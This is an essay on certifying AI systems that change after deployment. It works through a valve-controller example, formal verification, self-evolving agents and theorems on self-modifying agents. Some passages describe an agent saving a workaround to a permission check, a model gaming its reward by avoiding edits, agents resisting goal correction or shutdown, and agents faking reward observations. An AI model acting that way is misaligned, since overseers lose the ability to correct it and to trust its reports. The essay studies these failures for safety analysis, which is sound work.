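# Certifying AI systems that change after deployment, and the difference between altering actions and altering reasoning

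## What a certificate covers and what can change after deployment

Certification means establishing, before anyone uses a machine or program, that it will stay within stated limits. A certificate is a justified claim that a particular system will keep a stated property under stated conditions. Certification suits systems that stay mostly the same after inspection, but many AI systems don't. They store notes about past work, pick up new tools and retrain on what their users do, and a few rewrite parts of their own code while running. The certificate may then describe a version that is no longer running, which sometimes, but not always, invalidates it.

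For example, a controller might run the inlet valve of a gas tank whose pressure must never exceed 8 bar. The pressure rises 1 bar for each minute the valve is open and falls 1 bar for each minute it is shut. Once a minute, the controller reads the gauge. If the reading is below 6 bar, the controller opens the valve for the full next minute. Otherwise, it shuts the valve for that minute.

This controller is safe. Suppose a minute begins with the pressure at 7 bar or less. If the reading is below 6, the valve opens and the pressure ends the minute below 7. If the reading is 6 or more, the valve shuts and the pressure falls. Either way, the next minute also begins at 7 bar or less, so a tank that starts in this range stays in it, at least one bar below the limit.

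If the controller can learn, it might raise its threshold from 6 bar to 7.5 because a machine downstream stalls whenever the tank runs low. The valve would then open at 6.4 bar and again at 7.4, and the tank would reach 8.4. The proof is still correct, but it covers only a threshold of 6 bar, which the controller no longer uses.

A system's *selection rule* is whatever maps its history of inputs to its next action (the technical literature calls it a policy). The valve's selection rule is the threshold test. A *successor* is the version of a system that runs after a change, so the 7.5-bar controller is a successor of the 6-bar one.

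### The parts of a certificate

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the usual set-up in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also provide a proof when the answer is yes.

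For the valve, the system is the threshold test and its once-a-minute schedule, and the property is that the pressure never exceeds 8 bar. The environment is what the proof assumes: an accurate gauge, a valve that responds to commands, and pressure that changes by 1 bar a minute. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write the environment down to make such assumptions explicit; for a device driver, it might be a model of the operating system. A certificate also needs a method that connects these parts. For the valve, that method was proof, but larger systems often have to rely on tests or on a safety case, a structured argument tying each claim to evidence.

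The new threshold doesn't change the property being certified, since the limit is still 8 bar. But the certificate's description of the system is now out of date, so the certificate no longer supports its conclusion. The same method can be used again, but the proof fails when 7.5 replaces 6. Earlier evidence doesn't automatically apply to the new controller, even if it includes a thousand clean test runs of the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, fresh data, new surrounding software and new tools as changes that can each invalidate static evidence. It recommends a safety case that engineers keep revising, partly by comparing each version with the previous one.

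The assumptions about the environment can also fail, and less visibly. For example, a successor might flip the valve every second until the motor overheats and sticks. The assumption that the valve responds to commands would then be false, even though only the software was changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) raises this problem for robots, noting that a revised system can enter states or issue commands that its existing monitors were not designed to handle. Approving an update therefore requires checking the update and rechecking the guard's assumptions.

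A change does not necessarily void a certificate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed robot can lapse without an obvious failure, for example after a firmware update or the addition of a sensor. But it calls for full re-evaluation only after larger changes, such as a change to the robot's physical authority or core behavior, and allows targeted tests for minor ones. The valve example shows why that can be reasonable. If the valve opens only below a threshold of *c* bar, the pressure can never pass *c* + 1, provided the tank starts at or below that level. Every threshold up to 7 is safe. If the engineers had certified "any threshold up to 7 bar" instead of "a threshold of 6", the certificate would have remained valid through many updates, and they would have known to refuse an update to 7.5.

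### What can change in an AI agent, and who can change it

A present-day AI agent is a language model running in a loop with ordinary software. The model is a network whose behavior depends on numerical weights set in training. The software, called the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model selects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's state as four components: weights, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow. All four affect the next action, so the rule for selecting actions depends on the whole agent, not just the model.

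A certificate that covers only the weights can miss large changes in what an agent can do. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, report a case in which revising the harness and adding a written skill raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on a spreadsheet benchmark from 29.89% to 77.58% without changing the weights.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which internal states the agent can modify on its own, rather than by which components it has. For certification, who or what else can change the agent matters just as much.

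| Part of the agent | Developer | User | Outside data | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on output | Ships and updates it | Adds blocking rules in some products | Normally has no route in | Only if it can edit the filter's files |
| Context and stored memory | Writes standing instructions | Writes instructions and corrections | Can plant lasting entries | Writes notes for later sessions |
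| Tools and surrounding code | Releases new versions | Connects tools | A remote provider can alter its tools | Writes tools; in some designs, rewrites the code |
| Model weights | Retrains or replaces the model | Gives feedback that training may use | Can enter through training data | Usually only through a developer's pipeline |
| Learning procedure | Sets rewards and release tests | Seldom | Seldom | In a few recent designs |

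Filters can make a system's *executed action*, meaning what it does in the world, differ from the action its selection rule picks. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which guide the model's choices, from hooks, small programs that can block an action even if the model selects it. Adding a hook changes the executed actions without changing the model's weights or instructions.

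An AI system's memory can contain text from several sources. Claude Code loads instruction files that the user wrote and notes that the model wrote for itself from earlier corrections and preferences; in local sessions the note-taking is on by default. Microsoft (2026) also observed many real attempts by outsiders to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, through links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Harm can also arise without an attacker. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that gets past a permission check once, scores well on the task, and saves the workaround as a reusable skill, which makes a one-time lapse part of how the agent works.

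Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, a server can change its list of tools and notify every connected client. An agent can also change the code around its model. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits this code, called its harness, in the middle of a task, including its strategy for finding further improvements. The agent runs in production and has served on the order of 10,000 tasks. The bottom right-hand cell of the table therefore describes something that already exists, though it is still uncommon.

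An AI's weights are mostly static after deployment, although they are what most people have in mind when they picture an AI changing itself. Chen and colleagues note that the weights of deployed language models do not automatically change with new interactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code editor company Cursor describe one exception, a programming model that gets new weights as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs a set of tests before release.

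One episode at Cursor involved two rows of the table, because user behavior was changing the model's weights and the developers then changed the learning procedure. The model had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since the reward function never penalized code it had not written. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if the developers had not noticed this through monitoring and rewritten the reward function.

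By the account in Koch (2026), *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, whether Composer modified itself would depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the model alone, an outside trainer altered it. If the system includes the training pipeline, the change came from its own operation, which is the usual meaning of self-modification. Either way, the certificate for the old weights is out of date. Cases do differ in whether anyone independent gets to check the new version before it runs.

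### Why the certificate does not carry over by itself

The case against relying on a certificate issued before deployment goes as follows.

1. The certificate rests on facts about one selection rule, such as a threshold of 6 bar.
2. The system, or someone with access to it, can replace that rule after deployment.
3. Which replacement arrives depends on inputs that nobody knows when issuing the certificate: stalls downstream, users' reactions, the content of web pages.
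4. So the certificate does not carry over to the successor, unless something also constrains the replacement.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that most current safety practice certifies a system as it is at one moment. A certificate for today's policy does not cover the learner that will produce tomorrow's policy.

If its learning procedure never changes, we can treat the learning valve controller as a single selection rule that takes every past reading and stall as input and outputs a valve setting. On this view, learning doesn't replace the rule, and the engineers' mistake was to certify it only in its initial state. This seems right within limits. Seshia and colleagues saw the same two options for systems that learn: engineers must either account for future changes in the learner when they verify it, or repeat the verification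 as it changes. The first option takes a lot of work because the proof has to cover every history the learner might meet. The proof also stops applying when a developer rewrites the reward function, because that edit comes from outside the system it described.

Not knowing future inputs doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee, either. Nobody knew the tank's future pressures when certifying the original controller, but the proof covered all of them. In the model Chen and colleagues use, an agent's next version depends on a record of what it did, the feedback it received and the state of its environment, none of which anyone has in advance. A guarantee is still possible if someone can describe and check the set of possible successors. That can be done for "any threshold up to 7 bar", but it is far harder for "whatever code the agent writes next", and computability theory limits what any checker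 can decide about arbitrary programs.

The dispute is over the last clause of the argument, which begins with "unless". Constraints can act on a system's actions or on its reasoning.

The simplest place to add a safeguard is the executed action. A mechanical interlock on the tank can measure the pressure at the start of each minute and, if it is above 7 bar, hold the valve shut for that minute whatever the software orders. The pressure then falls whenever it starts above 7 bar, and no order can take it past 8 bar when it starts at 7 or below. This new proof does not depend on the controller's threshold, so it covers the 6-bar controller, the 7.5-bar one and a successor whose orders would otherwise burst the tank. It holds only if the interlock is a *fixed part*, a component that no permitted change can alter. If the software can reprogram the interlock, the new proof gives no more assurance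 than the old one.

The other place is the moment of replacement. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, imagine a robot with two loops. In the fast loop, it acts under a fixed rule, and in the slow loop, which runs over hours to months, it receives updates. The robot adopts a candidate update only if it falls within an admissible region. Exo has a working gate of this general kind. The agent may write any new harness, but a separate guardian that the agent cannot change decides whether the new version takes over. If the guardian rejects it, the old version keeps running. The same protected layer keeps a history that the agent can add to but not erase.

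Such a gate certifies only what it checks. Exo's default guardian tests whether the new code builds, so it would accept a valve controller with a threshold of 7.5 bar, because that code builds. Krentsel and colleagues say that their guarantees protect the history and prevent edits from bypassing the replacement check, however the agent chooses its edits, but do not by themselves ensure better behavior. They suggest that richer guardians could monitor a candidate over a longer period.

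Wang and colleagues agree that the gate must be outside what the agent can edit, and that hard limits on action are often the safest local defense. They question whether such limits are enough, and formal models of self-modification exist partly to make that question precise. An interlock needs something to measure and a safe fallback action, and a gas tank provides both. For an agent that edits code or answers correspondence, somebody first has to specify which actions are unacceptable. Wang and colleagues care most about whether people can still correct the system later, which may not be evident from anything it does today.

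## Altering an action and altering the reasoning behind it

Suppose the gauge on the tank reads 5.4 bar. The controller sends the command "open", but an operator changes that one command to "shut", so the pressure falls to 4.4 bar instead of rising to 6.4. A minute later the controller reads 4.4 and sends "open", as it always does at that pressure. The operator changed an action but not the rule for selecting actions, so the old proof still covers every later minute.

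A single bad override does limited damage here, because it takes two in a row to push the pressure past the limit of 8 bar. If the operator changes "shut" to "open" at the worst moment, with the tank at 7 bar, the pressure rises to 8 and the controller shuts the valve at the next reading.

Raising the threshold from 6 to 7.5 bar changes the controller's order at every reading from 6 up to 7.5, for as long as it runs. Changing a goal has a wider effect. If a controller works out its own threshold from the instruction "stay below 8 bar, and avoid stalls where you can", deleting the first half of that instruction changes today's threshold and every threshold it works out later. A system's *cognition* is the beliefs, goals, reasoning and learning procedure that produce its selection rule, whether or not the system is conscious.

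An override differs from a change in cognition mainly in whether engineers need to understand the system's reasoning to assess it, rather than in how many actions it affects. The mechanical interlock is a standing override that might alter thousands of orders in a year, yet engineers can certify it without knowing which rule produced them. To work out the effect of a new threshold, however, they have to look at the rule.

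### When good behavior has no local description

The valve's limit is an *action-level property*, meaning that an observer can judge whether it was respected from the sequence of executed actions and observations alone. Each action can also be judged separately, since opening the valve above 7 bar is unsafe whatever the reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that more general systems may have no safety limit that can be checked this way.

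A toaster's designer pictures the bread and the heating element and designs the toaster so that one heats the other safely. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so a cloth in the slot may catch fire. Even Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not fit this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many positions. If they had entered the moves they themselves thought good, the program would have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. So they gave up predicting its moves, but they could still justifiably expect those moves to lead toward a win under the rules of chess.

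Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, and they think that safety in a general system would need one too. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and no short description of their movements covers them all. Likewise, a system that works in thousands of unforeseen situations may have no simpler specification than "act so that the consequences do not harm people". A system can meet that specification by design only if it works out the consequences of its own actions. Verification then has to establish what the system is trying to do, because nobody can check its behavior in every situation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds bad, like an engineer who has no idea how an airplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. Such a promise is meaningful only if the checking procedure never approves an unsafe system. Computer scientists call such a procedure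 a *sound verifier*.

This seems right about chess moves, but a property can lack a local description and still be an action-level property. Anyone can tell from the moves whether Deep Blue won, although nobody could write down beforehand which moves were good. A record of the game is therefore enough to judge the result but arrives too late to prevent a loss, which matters a great deal when the loss is a burst tank. Checks on single actions can also be useful, since a chess interface can reject illegal moves without any access to the program's evaluation of them. Chess is also an easier case because its rules define winning exactly, and nobody has an equally exact definition of harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that inspecting a design "might" confirm that it searches for acceptable solutions.

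If a certificate covers a system's goal, it lapses when that goal changes. So it matters whether a system that could edit its own goal would do so.

### A model in which each action names the next rule

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this is true.

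In the usual mathematical model, an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. Everitt and colleagues keep this model but make each action a pair, consisting of an action in the world and the name of the selection rule that will choose the next action. In an ordinary minute, the valve controller outputs ("shut", "threshold 6"). In a minute when it modifies itself, it might output ("shut", "threshold 7.5"). An operator's override changes the first member of a pair, while self-modification changes the second and therefore how every later pair is chosen.

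The rules need names because a rule's output now includes a rule, and no set of rules can contain every rule that chooses among its members, since there are always more functions into a set than members of the set. Some rules therefore have no name. A natural set of names is the set of all computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into a rule.

The model also has a version in which the agent chooses its next goal instead of its next rule. This version is nearly as general, because any rule is optimal for some contrived goal, such as one that rewards only the actions that rule would take. In both versions the agent can make any modification at any moment. Real systems are more limited, but an agent that declines every harmful change when it can make any change would also decline them with fewer options.

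A goal in this model is a function that scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent then values an action as follows:

value of an action = expected score for this step + *γ* × value of what follows

Here *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Once an agent can modify itself, the formula becomes ambiguous about which goal supplies the score and which rule produces "what follows". Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of resolving these ambiguities.

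| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Rule assumed to choose later actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever goal is then in force | Either; the result is the same | Favors it | Acts only to keep itself running |
| Ignorant | Today's goal | Today's rule | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Today's goal | The successor's rule | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

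The running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface, and receives a reward for legal moves and for wins. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the agent's goal with a function that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent types the command because, by Theorem 14, a rule that always installs the constant goal achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − *γ*). Its moves on the board then no longer matter. In the worst case, the agent acts only to prevent anyone from changing the goal back, and it could be hard to stop. In milder cases, it might be indifferent to being switched off.

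Theorem 15 concerns two rules that take identical actions in the world but name different successors at one step. An ignorant agent's formula gives both the same value because it assumes that the current rule will go on choosing actions. So the agent might leave itself alone, or it might type a command that ruins its own ability to play, and it would calculate no loss. This follows naturally from designing an agent as if its actions could never affect itself.

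A realistic agent does not change its goal. If it adopted a constant goal, which gives every outcome the same score, its successor would have no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one and would lose games. The agent evaluates the change by its current goal, so those losses count against the change.

Theorem 16 generalizes this. If the first rule is optimal by the realistic formula, and neither the goal nor the agent's predictions depend on which modifications it has made, then at every step the action chosen by the rule in force is worth exactly as much, by the original goal, as the action the first rule would have chosen. The proof moves forward one step at a time. If a candidate successor would choose badly after an observation that has any chance of occurring, naming that successor lowers the expected value today, so an optimal rule never names it.

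Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula is expected performance by the original goal. Theorem 16 adds a result about successors that covers every optimal realistic agent. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that some optimal agent never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents and so gives little reassurance. Theorem 16 also allows useful changes, such as a faster program that makes the same choices, so designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the goal.

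### What Theorem 16 leaves open

The theorem holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may still behave terribly after an action that the agent would never take, and an override from outside creates exactly that situation. For example, a successor to the valve controller might behave perfectly as long as the valve has always done what it ordered, but order "open" forever once the valve has done anything else. If the agent's model of the world doesn't include operators, the agent values this successor as highly as a good one, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. The guarantee no longer holds once an operator steps in, so altering an action can expose bad reasoning that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

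The theorem also implies that a realistic agent will preserve a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original goal and assume that it captures what people want. If it doesn't, and the designers try to replace it, the agent will resist. The designers might expect to get the goal wrong at first and build the agent to refine it over time. But the refinement is a loss when measured by the agent's current goal, so the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying out uncertain actions usually lowers performance in the short term.

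This is a problem for certifiers because the agents that offer the best assurance of keeping their goal are also the ones whose goal is hardest to repair. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure in agents that learn, in which a change that improves performance now can make the agent less able to learn from later feedback. Training signals and runtime limits would still reach the agent but would no longer have much effect.

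The theorem leaves two narrower gaps. First, it permits an agent to tamper with its observations as long as its goal stays intact. A chess agent that keeps its goal of earning reward might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports rewards for games the agent didn't win. Second, the model assumes that the agent knows exactly which of its actions modify it, and how. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing that assumption as an important next step.

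### How small errors grow

The model's biggest assumption is that the agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but drops that assumption. Its agent is an *ε*-optimizer, which means that whatever has happened so far, the action it picks is worth at most *ε* less than the best one available.

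An agent that cannot modify itself stays within that margin at every step, but the margin may widen if the agent can. Suppose the rule in force at step *t* falls short of the best possible by *δ* from then on. Discounted to the first step, that loss is *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*. The first rule guarantees only that this discounted loss is at most *ε*, so *δ* can be as large as *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − *γ*).

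With *γ* at 0.9 and *ε* at 0.01, the agent starts out at most 0.01 short of a possible 10. The permitted shortfall passes 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and it reaches the full 10 at step 67.

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to this bound, using a chain of successors in which each version of the agent hands over to the next. Each version chooses between a good action, which scores 1, and a bad one, which scores 0. With the numbers above, versions 1 to 66 take the good action, and version 67 and all its successors take the bad one. Measured from step 1, the loss from this switch is just under 0.0096, which is within the margin. Version 2 is one step closer to the switch, so the loss measured from there is 0.0106, which is outside the margin. Putting version 1 back in charge at any time would give another 66 good steps, but no version in the chain does this.

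The model expresses the difference between altering actions and altering reasoning in numbers. A small error in an action on the world causes a small loss once. If the agent makes a small error in choosing its successor, the new version meets a slightly lower standard and then chooses the next version, so the standard can keep falling. The solution within the model is to require every successor to meet the original standard. Someone other than the agent has to apply that test, because the error is in the agent's own judgment.

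Errors in what the agent believes or values don't grow like this, provided it optimizes perfectly. If the scores its goal assigns to each step are off by up to *ε*, it loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), or 0.2 with the same numbers. If its predicted probabilities are off by up to *ε*, the bound is 2/(1 − *γ*) − 2/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*)), or about 1.65. Neither loss is negligible, but the bounds are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, and a similar fixed bound applies to an agent that discounts the future too steeply. The bounds stay fixed because, by Theorem 16, an agent that optimizes perfectly for a slightly wrong goal never installs a successor that is worse by that goal.

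These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do this badly. They assume unlimited self-modification and nobody to correct the agent. How much this should worry a certifier also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the discount reflects how much people care about later years, they never lose more than *ε* by their own standards. If the designers discounted the future only to make the calculation manageable, people at step 67 have a system that does everything wrong.

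Setting *ε* to zero recovers Theorem 16, but Tětek and colleagues' version holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability one. They say the original, stronger wording has easy counterexamples. But both papers assume that every observation has positive probability, and under that assumption the two versions seem to agree at any finite step.

### One changing rule or one fixed rule

An action and the reasoning behind it occupy different places in a pair, but Everitt and colleagues blur the line between altering one and altering the other in a remark about Q-learning. In this standard method, an agent estimates how good each action is in each situation and revises the estimates after every step. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, such an agent has not modified its rule, because the rule takes the whole history as its input. The learning valve controller can count as a single rule for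 the same reason.

The appendix shows, more strongly, that for every self-modifying agent in the model, there is an agent with one fixed rule that takes the same actions in the world after the same observations and has the same value. Someone watching only the valve and the gauge could therefore never distinguish a controller that rewrites its rule from a fixed controller with a long memory.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which gives the action that follows each sequence of observations, from the program that produces those actions. It defines the machine that runs the program as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, the interpreter takes the program, the internal state and the latest observation, and returns a new internal state and an action. Suppose the program is very short, never changes, and only carries out instructions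 it reads from the internal state. If the agent can write to that state, it can give itself new instructions. Engineers will disagree about whether this is a fixed program with changing data or self-modifying code. The same disagreement can arise over a language model with frozen weights that acts on its own saved notes.

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that whatever part of a system makes a change must itself stay unmodified, at least while the change is under way. That seems correct, but a fixed part does not necessarily limit what the system does. The interpreter in the example never changes, and it would run the program with a threshold of 6 bar or 60. Perrier is more concerned with systems that can also edit the tests used to recognize a later version as the same system. For ordinary software, version records and release procedures outside the program establish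 whether it is the same system. If a system could rewrite those too, a certifier would be unsure what the certificate covered.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the point. A thermostat, which follows a fixed rule mapping inputs to outputs, adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the same argument about an agent's boundary, using Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They argue that an observer has to make both choices, arbitrarily, before we can say whether a system is an agent. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave the formal definitions for later work.

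For certification, the choice is less arbitrary than that suggests, because whether the agent has permission to write to the file that holds the threshold does not depend on how anyone draws the diagram.

### Computation as internal action

Research on metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about next, also makes the distinction between actions and reasoning harder to draw. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. Their Othello program chose which lines of play to examine by the expected usefulness of doing so. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

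Even if thinking is a kind of acting, a certificate for actions is hard to extend to thinking, because simulating an action doesn't have the same consequences as taking it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) identifies this difference. An agent that tries out a real action bears the consequences, whereas simulating one usually takes only computing time, however terrible the action would have been. An agent that considers a disastrous move and rejects it is working properly, so a filter that blocked bad moves from consideration would make its decisions worse. In the paper's model, each computation reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount, and the agent must decide when to stop and act. On average, the best strategy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that amount. If perfect information would be worth 0.2 and each computation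 subtracts 0.01, the average is at most 20 computations.

Choosing computations perfectly is itself a hard computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the resulting regress, in which each level of reasoning needs another to manage it. Practical systems end the regress with a simple approximation, such as choosing each computation for its immediate benefit. So here too part of the system stays fixed, and this approximation is often quite crude.

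Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, extend the idea to language models that reason before they answer. They add a "thought state" to the standard model of an agent. At each step, the agent takes either an action in the world or a thought action, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward. In one example, an agent in a row of ten positions has two thought states. Its initial rule for choosing actions makes it always walk away from the goal in one thought state and straight to the goal in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without switching. Thinking helped only while part of the rule was still bad, and Hanna and Corrado prove that an agent following an optimal rule in their model never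 takes a thought action.

In this picture, thinking selects among sub-rules that the agent's rule already contains, so it can change every later action without changing the rule. For example, a valve controller with two thought states might use a threshold of 6 bar in one and 7.5 bar in the other. Engineers who tested it only in the first state would learn nothing about how it behaves in the second.

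A certifier needs to know whether the effects of a thought last. Russell and Subramanian analyze a mail-sorting machine whose internal state returns to its starting value after each letter. Nothing it computes about one letter can affect how it handles the next, so engineers only need to check how it handles single letters. In Hanna and Corrado's model, by contrast, the thought state persists until another thought action changes it. A computation whose effects carry over into later decisions has the same consequences as a self-modification, whatever the designers call it.

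### Agents that are part of their surroundings

All these models still assume that the agent has an inside and an outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes that assumption using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think of his own brain as part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and the world can change those parts. The standard theories of rational agents describe agents like Alexei, which the paper calls "dualistic". Agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels.

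Everitt and colleagues' model is dualistic in this sense because it separates the world action from the next rule. Their own examples don't always fit. In one, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, so the same movement is both an action in the world and a change to every later choice. Tětek and colleagues list their dualistic setting among their assumptions and accept that it may be impossible to define what counts as self-modification for an embedded agent. They also list indirect routes, such as manipulating the people in charge or influencing the development of a later system. An agent with no access to its own code could still use these routes to change its successor through ordinary actions alone.

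### What has to be proved

The distinction is still meaningful. The valve controller that learns fits each of the descriptions above. As a single fixed rule, it is safe if no possible history leads it to open the valve at 7 bar or more. As a fixed interpreter that reads a number from memory, it is safe if that number never exceeds 7. As a series of controllers, each specifying the next, it is safe if none of them ever specifies a successor with a threshold above 7. Under all three descriptions, the engineers must show that the threshold never passes 7.

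Changing what the certificate covers changes who has to ensure that the threshold stored in memory stays within its limit. If the certificate covers only the program, the threshold is an input, and the certificate must state an assumption about it that somebody else enforces. If it also covers the learning procedure, the certifiers have to prove the limit from the way the controller learns. The interlock is the exception because its proof holds for any threshold.

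Learning theory has a result with the same structure. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), the standard guarantees that a learner will generalize from limited data hold under self-modification only if the capacity of its models (roughly, the range of patterns they can fit) has a common bound across everything the agent's modifications can reach. Bounding only the models it uses today is not enough. The paper also treats changes to the learning algorithm as choices within ordinary learning theory, which fits the view that self-modification has no sharp boundary.

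An agent's memory is harder to certify if it can hold any program than if it holds only a threshold, because the proof has to cover everything the agent might write there. Studying the interpreter won't provide that proof, because the interpreter runs safe and unsafe programs in the same way.

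## What computability theory rules out

If an agent can write any program into its memory, no general procedure can establish whether everything it will write is safe. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

It is often easy to tell whether a program will stop. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could tell whether such a search would ever end. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

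Turing's result follows from a short argument. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is run on its own text, it loops if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it loops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

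*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this result from whether a program stops to nearly everything else about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's results, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof turns a question about the property into a question about stopping. Suppose a program W has the property, and a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks it. To find out whether some program M stops, write a program T that first runs M and then behaves like W. If M stops, T computes what W computes and has the property. If M never stops, T never produces anything and lacks it. An algorithm for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works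 for the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem also applies to what a program computes, not to how it is written. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) points out this focus in the classical results, which later work has generalized. An engineer can still easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains any instruction that writes to the valve's threshold.

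### A controller with a halting problem inside it

Suppose that every minute the valve controller reads the gauge and applies its threshold of 6 bar, as before, but also runs one step of some program M and saves M's state for the next minute. If M ever stops, the controller replaces its selection rule with "always open".

While M runs, the pressure stays at 7 bar or less. Once M stops, the valve stays open and the pressure eventually passes 8 bar. The controller is therefore safe forever exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that correctly judged every controller of this kind would solve the halting problem, so there is no such algorithm.

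The engineers in this example have a proof that the current rule is safe, and they can read the whole source code, including the replacement rule. They lack only a way to tell whether the replacement will ever happen. If M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the replacement never happens and the controller is safe, but an engineer certifying it in 1990 would have had to prove the theorem first.

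It is also harder to confirm that a controller of this kind is safe, as a certifier must, than to confirm that it is unsafe. Simulating an unsafe controller until M stops proves that it is unsafe. If the controller is safe, the simulation runs forever and never proves that M won't stop. Even a checker with unlimited time could not approve every safe controller without also approving some unsafe ones.

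A *complete verifier* approves every safe system. The argument rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete, but engineers can still build a sound one. It might approve only controllers that it can prove safe from a short list of rules. Such a verifier will reject some safe controllers, as sound verifiers for real software also do.

### What self-modification adds

The same controller can be written without self-modification. Its program could contain an ordinary branch that opens the valve if M has stopped and otherwise opens it only below 6 bar. No line of this program changes, and in every minute it sends the same orders as the self-modifying version. Judging it is just as hard, so self-modification does not create the undecidability.

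*A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey, 2009) shows how to convert programs that rewrite themselves, as malware does to avoid detection, into programs that don't. The possibility goes back to Turing's universal machine, a fixed interpreter that can run any program. Everitt and colleagues' fixed rule with a long memory is a similar case.

Self-modification does make checking harder in practice, partly because the code to be checked may not exist yet. In the version with the branch, "always open" is in the source code on the day of the inspection, so engineers who can't tell whether that line will ever run can delete it. If the controller will instead write its next rule next March, in response to stalls that haven't happened yet, they have nothing to delete. Converting the controller into a fixed interpreter doesn't help much, because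 the dangerous rule would still arrive later as data.

Self-modification can also remove restrictions that made checking feasible. Comparing the threshold with 7 is enough only while every successor is also a single threshold. Once the controller may install arbitrary code, the certifier has to check controllers that run M.
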